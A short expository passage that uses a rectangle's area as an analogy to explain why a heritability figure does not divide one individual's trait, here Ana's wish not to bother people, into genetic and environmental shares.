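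The rectangle that measures 9 by 4 metres is in both groups, but length accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in area in one group and 100 per cent in the other. The rectangle's own 36 square metres can't be divided into a part due to length and a part due to width, because its area is length times width, and halving either would halve the area.

A heritability of 40 per cent likewise does not mean that genes supplied 40 per cent of Ana's wish not to bother people and her upbringing supplied the rest. She needed both genes and surroundings to want anything at all. We can still ask whether she would have had that wish if she had grown up in Ruth's family. That question has an answer, but twin studies cannot provide it, because it depends on how Ana in particular would have responded to that family.
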